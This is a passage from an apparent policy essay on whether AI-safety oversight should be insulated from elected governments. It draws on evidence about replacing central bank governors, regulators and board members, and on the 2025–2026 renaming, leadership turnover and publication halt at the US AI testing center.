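The bargain therefore depends on whether the parties dread the far extreme more than they value getting exactly what they want. If they do, lopsided elections change the terms of the bargain, but the parties can still reach one. In the table's last row, the strict party rejects a strictness of 0.5, but a body that held strictness at 0.8 would reduce that party's loss from 0.1 to 0.04 and the lenient party's from 0.9 to 0.64.

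The calculation assumes that the parties bargain before they know who will win. Without the compromise, a party already in office would lose nothing this term, so it accepts only if 0.25 is no more than d × (1 − *p*), which matches the condition in de Figueiredo's version for a single policy scale. With d at 0.9, the range in which either party would accept as the incumbent narrows slightly, to between 0.28 and 0.72. If politicians value the next term half as much as this one, either party would accept as the incumbent only if the odds were exactly even. A law that takes effect after the next election avoids much of this difficulty, which favours something like Kydland and Prescott's delay.

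The example's largest omission is new evidence. Suppose that a serious accident moves the parties' wishes to 0.8 and 1. A body stuck at 0.5 now gives them losses of 0.09 and 0.25, while alternating governments with even odds would give each an expected loss of only 0.02. Both would be better off with the swings they had agreed to prevent. An overseer that may adjust to evidence avoids this, but then the parties are agreeing to trust someone's judgment instead of agreeing to 0.5, and they have to worry about who appoints the overseer and whether the industry will win the overseer over. The example also assumes that a lax term and a strict term cancel out, which may not be true if a dangerous model escapes during the lax one.

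### Whether AI safety can be delegated

Commitment problems run through nearly all of government, so they cannot justify insulation by themselves. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, makes this point in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. Expertise will not do either, he argues, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the tests he proposes instead. A legislature should hand a policy to a fully independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

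1. it can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
3. the government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy;
4. people can be confident that the tools will work, and experts outside the agency can judge them;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or about the distribution of political power;
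6. the legislature can properly oversee both the agency and the policy regime;
7. society can give officials enough esteem to make them care about achieving the goal.

AI safety plausibly has a commitment problem and certainly concerns a major social cost. The main difficulty is that success in meeting its goal is hard to measure. Critics of a central bank can check its record against a published inflation rate, but AI safety has no comparable measure. A year without a disaster may reflect good oversight or good luck. The number of blocked models is no guide either, since developers under an effective regime might submit few bad ones.

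Tucker found a similar difficulty in banking. Supervisors insist that they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, so outsiders learn how well the supervisors did only after a bank has failed. In his 2018 slides, Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and judges it inconsistent with democratic values. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same defect, since the public never saw the evidence. For finance, Tucker proposes a standard of resilience. Essential services should keep running under stress, and politicians should approve how much stress the system must withstand. Money and Banking mentions a limit on the expected frequency of crises like that of 2008.

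A legislature could similarly set limits on how much a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, or set how long safeguards must withstand skilled attackers, and leave the measuring to testers. Outsiders could at least argue about the results. But such a standard covers only dangers that someone has already thought of, and a test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove that there is none.

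Public preferences about AI are partly settled. Tucker contrasts financial stability, where nobody campaigns for more crises, with environmental policy, where the public is badly split. Hardly anyone wants an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about how much progress to give up to make one less likely. Mukunda cites a Johns Hopkins study in which even Americans who use AI daily and like it wanted it regulated, and a Pew survey in which about 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These findings show demand for a regulator, but not agreement on how strict it should be. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) objects that when Congress delegates a conflict it has not settled, it "merely relocates" the conflict and damages the legitimacy of better-justified delegations.

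The test about gains and losses supports a narrow remit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would become a chokepoint where interest groups could lobby for protection. A profession might seek a rule that a licensed human must review any AI output that competes with its members' work. That rule would concern incomes at least as much as safety, so unelected officials should not decide it.

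So AI safety as a whole fails Tucker's tests, though a short list of catastrophic dangers with thresholds set by the legislature might come close to passing. The tests are for agencies insulated from both the executive and the legislature, and few American regulators are. Congress can put pressure on the Securities and Exchange Commission through its annual budget, for example, and Tucker thinks the commission should not be fully insulated because it has to trade off competing values. An AI overseer that failed the tests could still be given partial protection.

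Tucker also observes that a specific objective limits how far politicians can change policy by choosing the people who carry it out. The labor board has no such objective, and its positions have reversed as politicians appointed new members.

A body that only tests and reports has less to justify because it makes no decisions, but it still needs some distance from the government. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, argues that an evaluator must be independent of vendors, the police and the parts of government that have "staked political capital" on AI's benefits. Otherwise, its findings may "safety-wash" decisions made for other reasons. The paper concedes that such a body could become the only one able to judge its own evaluations, which would make it hard for the legislature to oversee.

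### The democratic objection

Voters can remove a government if they dislike how it handles AI, but they cannot remove the members of an insulated body. Tucker, who supports such bodies within limits, treats this as the basic difficulty. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Control of the Bureaucracy*, sets out the majoritarian argument before disputing it. The argument is that most regulatory choices trade one value against another, that in a democracy the majority should normally settle such trade-offs, and that elected politicians respond to majorities more than appointed officials do. How much danger to accept in return for faster medical research is one such choice. Even a scientist who knew exactly how likely a model was to help a terrorist would not know how many delayed cures would be justified to avoid that risk.

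The 2024 election illustrates the objection. If an insulated commission had been in charge of Biden's AI policy, people who voted for the Republican promise to revoke it would not have gotten what they voted for, even though their party won.

Speed adds to the problem, because democracies make policy partly by trial and error, which works only if someone can correct the error in time. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 episode took three weeks. An official with a seven-year term and a mistaken theory of AI risk could do a lot of damage before the term ended, by allowing either too much or too little.

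Insulation also raises the question of whose views it protects. In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe credits earlier work on lobbying with the idea that institutions benefit some people, harm others and leave society worse off. De Figueiredo's result makes this more awkward for defenders of insulation, because the group with the most reason to insulate its programme is the one that voters usually reject. People who worry about AI might win one election after a frightening incident and write their views into a structure that remains after the fear has faded. People who want no restrictions could do the same after a good year.

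The overseer may also be a danger itself. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a body with great power over developers could demand backdoors, spy on their capabilities under the guise of safety reporting, or retaliate against those out of favour. It also cites the reversals of American policy since Biden's order as proof that nobody can assume a government will share the aims of safety policy. These concerns support insulating the overseer from politicians, but they support limiting its powers at least as strongly, because an insulated body is harder to correct when it goes wrong.

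Stephenson replies that moderate insulation can serve the majority better than full political control. Elected leaders may match the typical voter on average but still miss in one direction or the other each time, so some insulation can bring policy closer to what the majority wants by reducing the variation. In the worked example, a voter who wants strictness 0.5 loses nothing under the fixed compromise but loses every term when governments alternate between 0 and 1. This is true whether the loss is measured by squared or plain distance, so this voter gains even where the parties would never both agree to the compromise. The argument is a good answer to anyone who equates the president's wishes with the public's. But it depends on the agency staying near the middle, and an agency that its founders or the industry had pulled to one side would lose the advantage.

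Defenders of insulation sometimes add that an effective agency will earn the public's consent through its results. Wallach (2016), in *The administrative state's legitimacy crisis*, doubts that governments can solve the underlying problems quickly enough to earn consent this way. Success in AI safety would also be hard to see.

Jamison also questions whether insulation ever achieved much. Communications policy, merger enforcement, transport regulation and financial oversight all shifted substantially between administrations of both parties, although independent commissions ran them. In his view, American stability came from Congress, agencies and courts together, because none could easily rewrite the rules alone. He wrote this to reassure investors after *Trump v. Slaughter*. That decision gave the democratic objection constitutional force and, as Lawfare noted, ruled out an independent federal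 AI commission.

Jamison's observation about swings is right, and the labor board's history supports it. But it does not show that the protections did nothing, because policy might have swung further without them. Many of these commissions were also only lightly insulated. For example, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission resigns by convention when a new administration arrives. Jamison's reassurance fits frontier AI least well, because it relies on Congress having set rules that agencies apply and courts enforce, and Congress has set almost none for testing frontier models.

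The objection is strongest against insulating the general level of strictness. It is much weaker against stopping a minister from blocking one company's model or suppressing one test report, because voters seldom choose a government to do either. Tucker's proposals allow for this difference by letting elected legislators set and change the objective while the agency controls individual decisions. Any power to overrule those decisions should be written into the statute, and politicians should have to use it openly.

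## Replacing the people in charge after a change of government

A government that dislikes an overseer's decisions rarely has to overrule them, because it can replace the overseer. After that, no single decision need look like interference. But officials also leave because their terms end or they did the job badly, so a count of departures is weak evidence of political interference unless it separates them by cause.

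In normal turnover, an official's term runs out or they leave for personal reasons, and a successor is chosen through the usual procedure. In a political replacement, the government removes an official early or declines to reappoint them because it wants a different policy or a more loyal person. A purge removes many people at once for their associations, regardless of what each of them did in the job.

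### How often central bank governors lose their posts

Central banks offer the best data, because nearly every country has one, with a single named head and usually a term set by law. In 1995 the economists Alex Cukierman and Steven Webb proposed measuring a central bank's political vulnerability by the share of political transitions that were followed by a new governor within six months. They found governors more vulnerable in developing countries than in industrial ones, and more vulnerable after a change of regime than after an ordinary change of government. The measure's weakness is that it counts a governor whose term expired during those six months the same as one whom the new government forced out.

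Dreher, Sturm and de Haan's *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (2010) estimated the probability that a governor leaves before the legal term ends, using data for a large set of countries from 1970 to 2005. Elections and political instability both raised that probability. In an earlier study of 137 countries, *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), the same economists had found that inflation also causes governors to lose their jobs. They concluded that the turnover rate is a poor indicator of independence. A country may change governors often because they perform badly, and most people would want a government to be able to replace them for that reason.

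Sorting the departures properly requires reading about each one. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) did this in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* for all 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks from 2000 to 2024. They first set aside changes that followed clear rules if the press mentioned neither a quarrel with the government nor political favour towards the successor. All three then independently read the coverage of the remaining cases and excluded departures over personal scandals, such as the Swiss governor's resignation in 2012 over his wife's currency purchase. They classed 50 of the 132 changes, or 38 percent, as politically motivated. The share was 48 percent in emerging markets and 13 percent in advanced economies.

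Political changes of governor were concentrated in a few places. Eleven of the 28 central banks had none, while in four emerging markets they made up at least three-quarters of all changes of governor. Governors who left in a political transition had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. Of their successors, 32 percent had made their careers in central banking, compared with 56 percent of other new governors, and 30 percent belonged to a party when they started, compared with about 5 percent.

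The method depends on judgment, but it includes cases that a count of early removals would miss. For example, Raghuram Rajan left the Reserve Bank of India in 2016 at the end of his three-year term, but he left after weeks of public attacks, and every governor in the previous two decades had received a two-year extension.

The 38 percent includes governors pushed out by a sitting government as well as those replaced by incoming presidents, as in Argentina in 2015 and 2023, so it does not measure the effect of elections alone. A governor's staying in office also does not prove that the government has not interfered. SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence*, which uses data for about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018, describes how legal protections eroded without governor dismissals.

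### The boards of state-owned companies

Ministers usually have more freedom with state-owned companies. The political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik gathered data on 1,242 people nominated to managerial boards at companies majority-owned by the Austrian federal government between 1995 and 2010. He reports in *Political Appointments to State-Owned Enterprises in Austria* that patronage appointments depended on which parties were in government, which party held the responsible ministry, how large the company was and how important the post was.

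*Political Control and Managerial Survival in State-Owned Enterprises* (2014) argues that managers of state-owned companies lose their jobs when they want different things from the politicians above them, or when those politicians disagree among themselves. If so, a manager whose party has just lost power is at risk of dismissal however well the company is doing, and managers under a coalition government can be at risk even without an election.

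Average board tenure reveals little about whether a new government replaces the people in charge, as Polish data show. *Zróżnicowanie składów zarządów i rad nadzorczych polskich spółek akcyjnych*, by Szarzec, Totleben and Piątek, compares the boards of 6,489 joint-stock companies from 2001 to 2017. Management boards lasted two years and three months on average, and those in state-owned companies only several days less, even though power changed hands between rival parties several times in those years. State-owned boards could still have changed together after elections while private boards changed at scattered times, because an average doesn't show timing. *How Do Politicians Capture a State?*, by the same three economists, examines the movement of people on and off state-owned companies' boards and presents it as evidence of party patronage.

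Before the October 2023 election, Poland's opposition Civic Coalition published 100 pledges. Number 68 was to dismiss every member of the management and supervisory boards of companies in which the Treasury held shares, then recruit transparently for the posts. The coalition won office with its allies, and Emerging Europe's *Poland’s state-owned enterprises need genuine reform, not more politicking* describes the wholesale replacement of boards that followed under Borys Budka, the minister of state assets.

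By the definition above this was a purge, because the pledge took no account of how any individual had performed. But it had a better claim to legitimacy than most purges because voters knew about it in advance, it applied to everyone, and its stated aim was to get politics out of the companies. A government that believes its predecessor filled the boards with party loyalists can't leave them in place without rewarding the capture, so the choice of replacements is what matters. XYZ's *State-owned enterprises* later examined whether the new chief executives at nearly 30 of the most important companies had ties to the coalition and whether they were staying in their jobs, and the results were mixed.

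This also happens outside Poland. Alberta dismissed the whole board of its public investment manager, AIMCo, in 2024, and Brazilian presidents have repeatedly replaced the head of the oil company Petrobras.

### Why formal independence can attract party appointees

In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Ennser-Jedenastik found that regulators with stronger legal protection were more likely to be led by people with ties to a governing party. He identified about 700 people appointed between 1996 and 2013 to lead more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries, and searched their biographies for such ties, which included having held office for the party, stood as its candidate or worked for its politicians. He then compared the results with an index of formal independence, on which a regulator scores higher if, for example, its leaders have long, non-renewable terms,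 are appointed by someone other than a minister, and are hard to dismiss.

In the least independent fifth of cases, 14 percent of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with around 20 percent in the middle three-fifths and 35 percent in the most independent fifth. The share also varied by country, from half of all appointees in Austria to none in Denmark or Finland. The pattern held after accounting for each agency's size and age and for differences between countries, which could otherwise have explained it if countries with more party appointees also favoured independent agencies. The estimated chance of a party appointee rises from 3 percent at the bottom of the independence index to more than 25 percent at the top.

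He explains in scilog's *Between party politics and independence* that governments "did not just accept the loss of control" but looked for another way to keep it. A minister who can give an agency orders does not much care who runs it. Once the law takes away that power, choosing the leader is the main influence the minister has left, and a like-minded leader will often do what the minister wants without being told.

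Long protected terms make it more attractive for a governing party to install its own head. Suppose a party expects to govern for four more years and then quite possibly lose. If the next government can dismiss the head, the appointment is useful to the party only for those four years, whereas a head with a protected seven-year term would stay three years into the rival's time in office. This applies Terry Moe's logic of tying a successor's hands to an appointment instead of a statute.

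Ennser-Jedenastik also mentions less strategic explanations. Agencies may offer jobs for party friends where the ordinary civil service is hard to get into, and the public may pay less attention to appointments there. He doubts that rewards are the main motive, partly because other research on Europe finds that parties now use patronage mostly to control a fragmented state. Causation could also run the other way, if lawmakers in countries with a heavily politicised public sector see more need to write independence into law. He allows for differences between countries, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

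*(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) found something similar at central banks. The study covered 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020, a period in which many countries strengthened their central banks' legal independence. It scored each new governor's independence from the government using biographies, international press coverage and the opinions of 262 academic economists. Governors did not become more independent as the legal protections grew stronger. Where a central bank had the power to set monetary policy, reforms meant to shield the governor were associated with markedly more political appointments. This tendency was weaker in countries under outside constraint, such as those joining the European Union or borrowing under an International Monetary Fund programme, which suggests that politicians behave differently when someone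 whose support they need is watching the appointment.

The regulatory finding is less secure for the top job than for leadership teams. Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control* covers only agency heads, about 300 of whom served between 2000 and 2013. Government supporters made up 20 percent of heads in agencies with low formal independence, 29 percent in the middle group and 23 percent in the most independent group, which shows no clear pattern. This breakdown does not adjust for country, so it does not refute the other study. Still, it is odd that the link appears weaker for the post where a loyal appointee would be most useful.

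In the same data, heads with ties to an opposition party were more likely to lose their posts early than heads with no party ties. It made no difference whether the party was already in opposition when they were appointed or went into opposition when the government changed. In an agency with average legal protection, their risk of removal was 3.8 times as high after one year, 2.3 times after two and 1.7 times after three. In well-protected agencies, the extra risk disappeared. These results rest on only a few dozen heads with opposition ties, but *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), a study of 87 regulators, also found that heads with more formal independence were less vulnerable to a change of government.

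Job protection seems to curb partisan dismissals but not partisan appointments, and it may make those worse. A law that gives the head of an AI regulator a long, secure term but lets the governing party alone choose that person would mostly help whichever party is in office when the post first falls vacant. If a rival party then took power, it could not remove the loyalist it inherited and might feel justified in attacking the agency by other means.

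A government can also get around modest protections against dismissal by making the job impossible. *Credibility vs. Control* recounts how Portugal's energy regulator proposed in 2006 to let electricity network charges rise by up to 16 percent. The Socialist government capped the rise at 6 percent by decree. The regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest, and the government dismissed him at once so that he could not appear before a parliamentary committee. Two weeks later it appointed an economist who had been a state secretary in earlier Socialist cabinets.

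### What replacement does to performance

Good evidence on performance comes almost entirely from central banks, because their results are published every month. Ioannidou and colleagues found that when a governor's independence score was one standard deviation higher, inflation during their tenure was 0.46 percentage points lower and the likelihood of a sovereign debt crisis was 4.1 points lower. They warn that this does not show political appointees cause inflation, since governments may appoint loyalists when prices and debts are already rising.

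Bolhuis and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of political transitions by comparing the two years after each one with the same months in countries that had no change of governor, controlling for earlier movements in inflation, growth, interest rates and the exchange rate. After a political transition, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and growth picked up for a while, which was roughly what the politicians wanted. Expectations of long-run inflation remained stable if the new governor had conventional views on monetary policy. Otherwise, they rose by a percentage point more than in the comparison group, with no gain in expected long-run growth.

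That result matters for judging replacements in general because it separates the political motive for an appointment from the appointee's views, which critics often conflate. Choosing a governor for political reasons did modest harm when the person was orthodox. Most of the lasting damage came with governors who also held unusual views about the job. However, 36 percent of political transitions produced an unorthodox governor, compared with 12 percent of other transitions.

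Investors also seem to care whether a central bank governor finishes their term. Moser and Dreher (2007), in *Do Markets Care About Central Bank Governor Changes?*, followed daily exchange rates, share prices and government bond markets in 20 emerging economies, and traced the bad reactions mainly to governors who left early.

There is much less evidence outside central banking. The political scientist David Lewis compared the grades that George W. Bush's budget office gave to US federal programmes, and found that programmes run by political appointees scored lower than those run by career managers. Because he compared types of manager, his results are little help in judging the disruption caused by replacing many people at once.

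PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, is the obvious example of such a shock. President Hugo Chávez had been in office since 1999, so the shock did not follow an election, but he was trying to take control of a company whose managers were used to running it themselves. In December 2002 many of those managers and their staff joined a general strike that aimed to force him out. Oil production fell from around three million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. The strike collapsed early in 2003, and the government dismissed some 18,000 employees, nearly half the workforce.

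The dismissals do not explain everything that went wrong at PDVSA afterwards. Production collapsed because of the strike, before most of the strikers lost their jobs. It recovered much of the lost ground within months under the remaining staff and new hires, though by most independent estimates it never returned to its old level for long. Losing thousands of experienced engineers and geologists very probably contributed to the later decline, but years of low investment, the diversion of oil income to social programmes and, much later, American sanctions probably did too. The strike also complicates the moral case against the dismissals, since many employers would dismiss people who shut down the business for two months. They still amount to a purge because of their scale and because they left the company unable to resist the president as it had before.

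### The American removals of 2025

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration removed leaders at several public bodies. Its legal power to remove them differed from body to body.

After the US government changed hands in 2025, the new administration could easily replace the leaders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from banks. Both have been in conservatorship, a form of government control, since the financial crisis of 2008, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency is both their regulator and their conservator. Days after becoming the agency's director in March 2025, William Pulte removed 14 directors from the two boards and made himself chairman of both. Freddie Mac's chief executive lost her job the same week. Pulte didn't need a shareholder vote, and he now led the boards of the companies his agency regulated. Any plan for the US government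 to both regulate an AI developer and own part of it would have to guard against a regulator taking over the developer's board in the same way.

The Tennessee Valley Authority is a federally owned electricity company in the American southeast. Its nine board members serve staggered terms so that no president appoints everyone at once. Trump dismissed one director in late March 2025 and the board's chairman a few days later. Tennessee's two senators had just publicly criticised the board for moving too slowly on nuclear power, so a recognisable policy dispute lay behind the removals. Because several seats were already empty, the dismissals left four members, one short of a quorum, and for months the board could not make major new decisions. Staggered terms slow a takeover only if a president is willing to wait for vacancies. A president who dismisses members instead can leave the organisation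 without a working board.

The law allowed a president to dismiss members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under Biden, without citing any of these grounds. The White House said that organisations work better when their leaders pull in the same direction. Three weeks earlier Trump had ordered the commission to license reactors faster. Like the dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Reserve, Hanson's tests how far for-cause protection limits a president.

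All of these replacements were political, and the administration made little effort to hide it. They were all far smaller than the one at PDVSA. Their effect on performance is mostly unknown, and for a nuclear regulator it may stay unknown for a long time, because a slightly laxer safety review can go decades without visible consequences.

### The US testing center's changes of leader

No statute protects the head of the US testing center, and in 2026 the center had two directors in about three months and then had no director. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, but within days he no longer had the job.

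There are two accounts of why the department replaced Burns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

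The accounts do not directly contradict each other, because the Commerce Department never said what was wrong with Burns. The motive in the Post's version fits the timing, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk only the month before and the two sides were in court. For that version to be true, the White House must have overlooked the most recent job of someone the department had just hired, but that is easy enough to believe if the department had not consulted the White House.

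A government might keep a developer's recent employee from testing that developer's models as an honest safeguard against industry capture. If that was the concern, the government could have required Burns to stand aside from decisions about Anthropic or published a rule covering recent staff of every developer, but it announced neither. By the Post's account, this was closer to punishing a former Anthropic employee for the company's quarrel with the president.

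Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios for *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that candidates for the permanent job were already under review. In its April statement, the department had called Fall the center's next director without mentioning that the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become head of the center's parent institute on 30 June, took over as acting director, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Raman was still doing both jobs in November, ABC News reported.

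All of this happened within one administration, not after a change of government. It is hard to say how the turnover affected the center's work. In June, while Fall was still in charge, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, so the later vacancy does not explain why they stopped appearing. When members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, the center had no permanent director to answer them.

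## Rewriting mandates, budgets and reporting lines

A government can change what an overseer does without replacing any of its officials. It can repeal the order that established the body, rename it, narrow its purpose, hold down its budget, stop it from publishing, make it report to someone else, or give its work to another body. How hard this is depends largely on the overseer's legal basis. The easiest body to redesign is a unit that rests only on an earlier minister's decision.

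Since 2025 the Trump administration has renamed the US AI testing center twice, rewritten its purpose, restricted its publications and drawn it closer to the White House, all without a vote in Congress.

### The US testing center from 2023 to 2026

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. The center began days later as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) credits the order with establishing the institute, but Mitchell writes that the Commerce Department created it at Biden's direction. Mitchell's account fits better with what happened in January 2025, when Trump revoked the order but the institute survived, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump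 administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. The revocation did end a requirement that developers of the very largest models report their safety-test results to the government, but it left voluntary testing alone.

A month later the institute faced a threat that had little to do with AI. Meyer cited reports that NIST was about to dismiss as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees, choosing people still on probation, which usually lasts a year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Meyer concluded that the institute was "effectively done for", which turned out to be wrong. But a general staff cut like this can cripple a new oversight body even if nobody in the government intends it to.

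The deliberate change came in June 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. The center would be the industry's main point of contact in the government. It would still sign voluntary testing agreements and evaluate models, but concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

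Observers disagreed about how much this changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the Center as keeping its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

The center's later work mostly supports the first reading. According to Transformer, it kept testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden. OpenAI and Anthropic maintained their relationships with it from that period, and in May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST (2026) said that developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.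 Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section on the three new agreements from its website without explanation, though nothing suggests that it cancelled the agreements.

Carvao's worry still has some force because of the tasks the department added. An agency that lobbies foreign governments against strict rules is in an awkward position if its own tests show that an American model is dangerous, because those governments would cite the results in reply.

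### The halt to published evaluations

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump's order on voluntary testing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing for the government's own use. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work the center was already doing.

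A pause on all reports hides whether the government acted on them. The argument for secrecy is that details of an attack can help attackers, much as with the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a tester can withhold the dangerous details and still publish its main findings.

The first prominent objection came from the president's own party. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Budd supported a large role for the National Security Agency and wanted it to work alongside the center. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

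Reports of that kind soon reappeared. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, came out on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute, followed on 23 July. There is no public evidence that the letter prompted these reports. The center has also published guidance for developers, most recently NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until February 2027. ABC News's statement in November that the center had stopped publishing its research was therefore too sweeping.

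The public still lacks reports on American models. In NIST's list of the center's news, all the evaluations of individual models since the June 2025 renaming concern Chinese ones. American models appear in the Kimi K3 assessment mainly for comparison. This pattern began before the halt and may have an innocent explanation. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, whereas American companies share unreleased models in confidence and could stop sharing them if the results were embarrassing. Still, a government that publishes the faults of foreign products but not domestic ones gives its own industry an advantage, whatever its reasons. The government has not published the June instruction, so outsiders can't tell whether it blocked reports on American models that were otherwise ready for release.

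The center's published reports may also have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August that the center's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the center was supposed to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna asked why the administration had blocked reports and removed the page about the testing agreements, and he asked for answers by 1 September.

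### A second renaming and a line to the White House

The second name change was much less significant than the first. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is the 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI" and almost no other changes.

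The reporting line matters more, though the evidence for it comes from unnamed officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. If so, Cairncross already shared control of it when he helped to halt its reports in June, and Budd had sent his letter to the right people. In November ABC News described the new arrangement as informal, and NIST was still issuing the center's guidance later that month.

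The White House said it had to bring the center's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made because coordination with the Commerce Department was poor. That is a fair description of the problem, and officials who work near the president's advisers might be harder to ignore.

In the discussions about Mythos, however, having a powerful patron did not give the testers influence. Cairncross, who has co-managed the center since April according to The Information, took part, but the center's findings still seem to have counted for little. Moving the officials themselves might do more, but the patron could then also soften a finding before anyone outside saw it, and an informal arrangement leaves no order for Congress or a court to examine. A formal transfer, with a published rule that the testers sign off their own conclusions, could offer the same access to the president at less risk. Bills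 in Congress would at least write the center's duties into law.

The government has kept the center weak without cutting its budget. A loan supplies about a third of the center's money for 2026. The executive branch decides whether to make such loans, so a future administration could shrink the center by not arranging another.

### Britain's renamed institute

British ministers renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after an international summit in Paris where neither Britain nor the United States signed the declaration. Meyer reports that the ministers explicitly dropped the institute's work on societal problems such as bias and AI-driven disinformation. The American center's new purpose, set four months later, was narrower in a similar way.

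The British renaming makes it harder to attribute the American one solely to the 2024 election. A Conservative government founded the British institute in 2023, and a centre-left Labour government renamed it seven months after taking office. Governments with quite different politics were turning from broad talk of safety towards national security at about the same time. Lutnick's attack on censorship was partisan in tone, but the narrower list of risks was not limited to one party.

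The British institute did much better afterwards. Labour inherited it from its rivals and kept funding it. It has a much larger budget than the American center and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. Renaming a body can signal that a government intends to weaken it, but the body's budget over the next few years is better evidence of whether the government does.

### The 2025 order on nuclear regulation

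A body created by statute is harder to redirect. Congress created the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission through a 1974 act, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. Trump nevertheless tried to make extensive changes to the commission through Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025.

The order required the commission to rewrite its regulations wholesale and issue final versions by November 2026. It gave the commission at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor, and a year to decide on extending the life of an existing one. The commission had to reorganise and cut its staff, although it could add people to work on licensing. The order also reduced the role of the expert committee that reviews reactor safety to the minimum the law requires. An earlier order had required independent agencies to submit their important draft rules to the White House for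 review.

The most contentious instruction concerned radiation. The commission's limits are based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion. Some scientists think the model overstates the danger of very small doses. In 2021 the commission refused petitions to abandon it, citing the advice of national and international expert bodies. Four years later, Trump's order required the commission to reconsider. A change of president had reopened a scientific question that the regulator had settled, which looks like an electoral swing, though the order left the commission free in principle to reach the same answer.

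Faster licensing was an ordinary policy goal with support in both parties. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by large majorities, and Biden signed it. The act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power. The commission's mandate thus changed twice in about a year, first by an act of Congress and then by a president's instructions. The act went through committees and amendments, and a later president would need another act to undo the change, but could revoke the instructions with a signature. Any rules the commission adopts because of those instructions will still remain in force until they are replaced, which is a slow process.

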